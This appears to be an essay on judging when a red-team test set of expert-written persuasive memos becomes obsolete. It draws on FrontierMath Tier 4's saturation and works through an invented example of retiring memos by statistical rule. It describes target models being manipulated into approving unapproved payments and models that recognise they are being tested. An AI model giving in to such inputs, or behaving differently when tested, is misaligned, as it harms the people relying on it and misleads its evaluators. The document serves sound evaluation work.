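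FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, ended because models solved it, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). The best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the section saturated. Astra itself scored 97.6%, which matches 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. Epoch AI thus required each problem to have been solved by some model on some attempt, but didn't require one model to solve them all in a single run.

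Epoch AI had repaired the test before making that decision. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, after two models had looked for suspicious problems and mathematicians had reviewed the ones they found. Without such a check, wrong answers in the key could have made models appear stuck, as the faulty tests did in SWE-bench Verified.

The tester can copy the audit, but she shouldn't copy the rule that one success is enough. A model is unlikely to guess the answer to a research problem, but a generator's memo may beat the philosopher's just because one judge was tired. If enough generators try often enough, each of the philosopher's memos will lose at least once.

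A proxy set becomes obsolete when generators catch up with the experts who wrote it, which can happen while target models still fail half of it. This differs from a benchmark with right answers, which stops being useful when the models tested on it become too good.

Epoch AI could respond to saturation by moving to unsolved problems, because software can verify a proof that no mathematician has found. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open conjectures, and the best model, Astra, scored 3%. Expert-written memos are harder to replace this way, since software can't verify that a memo resembles what a future AI would write.

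### What a pass and a failure still show

An obsolete set can still reveal faults, and developers should fix these urgently because anyone with a current model could produce similar memos. But passing the set is very weak evidence of how the target model would respond to future memos.

Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a target would resist future memos, and that any model that would resist them would also pass today's set. While the set is ahead, a model that would give in to future memos might pass it 30% of the time. A pass then raises her confidence that the target would resist to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 77%. Once the set is obsolete, a model that would give in might pass 90% of the time, so a pass raises her confidence only to 53%. Under these assumptions, a failure shows that the target would give in, whether or not the set is obsolete.

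The tester should therefore keep running the retired memos to catch faults, as software developers rerun old tests after each change, but should report the results separately. Even a failure is ambiguous if the target recognised the test.

She also has to explain what the old results mean. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every retirement notice include such guidance. For a proxy set, she should mainly record which generators the experts were ahead of when each target model passed, because a pass from 2024 is evidence only about content somewhat beyond what that year's models could generate.

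### Reading the evidence together

Blind comparisons, effects on target models and discriminator tests can give conflicting results. The table combines these methods but is not an established standard. It assumes that the tester got the best output the strongest generator can produce, that target models take the test seriously and that the memos haven't leaked.

| Blind comparison | Effect on target models | Discriminator | Verdict |
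|---|---|---|---|
| Experts win | Experts' inputs cause more failures | Separates the sources | Ahead: keep |
| Experts win | No difference | Separates the sources | Ahead in quality: keep, and check that the test can detect a difference in effect |
| Experts win | Models' inputs cause more failures | Separates the sources | Ahead in quality only: keep, and add the models' inputs |
| Experts lose | Experts' inputs cause more failures | Separates the sources | Ahead in effect: keep if the effect survives rewording |
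| Level, or experts lose | Level, or models' inputs cause more failures | Separates the sources | Obsolete: the remaining difference is probably style |
| Level | Level | At chance | Obsolete, if the estimates are precise |
| Too few results to tell | Too few results to tell | Any result | No verdict: collect more data |

If expert-written inputs are lower in quality than model-written ones but cause more failures, they still do something that current models' inputs don't, so the set isn't obsolete yet. But the extra failures may come only from the philosopher's style, and a future AI probably won't write like him. If his memo no longer causes more failures than the model-written ones after a single model has reworded them all, it should be dropped from the set.

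The decision is easier when the expert's texts are distinguishable from the model's but no stronger. If a discriminator can spot the philosopher's jokes, that gives the tester no reason to keep his memos. If a measure trained on successive generations places a memo beyond the newest one, she might look at that memo again, but the measure is too untested to justify keeping it.

If judges prefer the expert-written memos to the generator's, the tester should count that lead in quality even when the expert memos cause no more failures. A perfectly robust target model would hold every payment, whoever wrote the memo, so all the memos would look useless. If she kept only the memos that defeat the model she is testing, no model could ever pass. She should therefore measure the memos' effect on models other than the one she is about to clear.

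### Three hundred memos and a rule

Akhtar and colleagues and San Joaquin and colleagues both advise planning for a test's retirement when creating it. One reason is that companies have little incentive to drop tests that make their models look good, and a test's developers may want to defend their reputations, as San Joaquin and colleagues point out. A tester who has paid for 300 memos has similar reasons to keep them.

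In this invented example, she writes down her rule before seeing any results:

- A memo leads in quality if at least four of five judges prefer it to the generator's best of ten drafts, and at least four of five new judges do too.
- It leads in effect if it causes at least 10 more unapproved payments in 100 runs than the generator's memo does, and still does so after a model has reworded both.
- A memo that leads in neither retires.
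- The whole set retires when fewer than 100 memos remain.

The second panel reduces the number of expert memos kept by luck. If judges had no real preference, at least four of five would still choose the expert's memo 19% of the time, which would keep about 56 of the 300. Requiring a second panel to agree reduces that to about 11. If both memos really caused payment in 10% of runs, a lead of 10 payments would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

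The minimum is 100 memos because if a target model fails none of 100 independent memos, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for memos of that kind is about 3%. For n memos, the limit is about 3/n.

Five of the memos show how the rule works:

| Memo | First panel for the expert | Second panel for the expert | Payments in 100 runs, expert vs generator | After rewording | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
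| 12 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 31 vs 14 | 29 vs 15 | Stays: leads in both |
| 87 | 1 of 5 | Not needed | 24 vs 9 | 22 vs 10 | Stays: leads in effect |
| 140 | 2 of 5 | Not needed | 19 vs 6 | 9 vs 8 | Retires: style caused the effect |
| 203 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 vs 0 | Not needed | Stays: leads in quality |
| 251 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 vs 11 | Not needed | Retires: first panel was probably luck |

Across the whole set, 36 memos lead in both quality and effect, 54 in quality alone and 18 in effect alone. The other 192 lead in neither and are retired.

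On average, the model-generated memos are now ahead of the expert-written ones. The experts win 44% of the first panel's judgements, and their memos cause payment in 9% of runs, against 12% for the generator's. However, 108 of the 300 expert memos still lead, and retiring the whole set would discard them. Under the tester's rule, those 108 continue as a smaller set with a new version number, and she stops using results from the full 300 as evidence about future content.

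Using the smaller set can change what she concludes about a target model. Suppose a new model reads each of the 300 memos once and pays 15 times, for a 95% pass rate. If 12 of those payments followed memos that are still ahead, the model failed on 11% of that set and under 2% of the retired memos.

San Joaquin and colleagues generally recommend fully retiring a test when its basic assumption no longer holds. A proxy set is based on the assumption that experts write something models can't. This can be false for some memos and still true for others, so retiring part of the set makes more sense here.

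She should apply the rule at every major model release. In Akhtar and colleagues' sample, about 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were already saturated. Expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, though they also tended to be newer. Keeping test data private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Secrecy protects a proxy set from leaks, but it doesn't stop models from overtaking it.

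Perhaps a dozen of the 108 remaining memos passed by luck and may fail the next round even if models don't improve. The tester should commission replacements now, because the whole set will be retired if nine memos are removed.

### What could replace the memos

She can't ask a current model for more memos, because anything that model can write is not ahead of it. The objection applies differently to the three obvious replacements.

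Giving experts more time might well keep their inputs ahead of models for longer, since most participants in the study of research ideas thought of theirs on the spot. The mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 typically put several weeks of research into each problem, according to 量子位, and models needed fourteen months to solve them all. That is a useful lead, but much shorter than the decades Epoch AI said some of the problems might last. Mathematicians can also put weeks of work into a problem with one checkable answer, and a philosopher may not gain as much from an extra month on a two-page memo.

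Experts could also write with models. The philosopher might supply the central argument and have a model expand it into a full file. The objection applies only if the model could have produced the same file without him. The tester can check this by comparing the joint memos with the model's own, using the same number of drafts for each. AI coaching did not close the gap for elite debaters, but they still had to type every message themselves, so the result is weak evidence about joint writing.

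Having experts pick the best of many model samples takes the least effort, but the objection applies most strongly to it. With perfect selection, a memo that the philosopher picks from 1,000 drafts would beat 99.9% of single drafts, but it would beat another tester's best of 1,000 only half the time. The philosopher adds something only if he recognises good drafts that an automatic selector would miss.

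Samples that today's model writes once in a thousand attempts are better suited to testing target models against the strongest current content than to standing in for a later model's output, because a determined person could already find them. There is still a case for the second use, since a later model may write such samples routinely.

The safest way to build the core of a new set is to give experts more time, adding joint memos wherever they are better than what the model writes alone. If the model can match everything that both methods produce, the tester no longer has a stand-in for future content, and she should say so whenever she reports that a target model passed.
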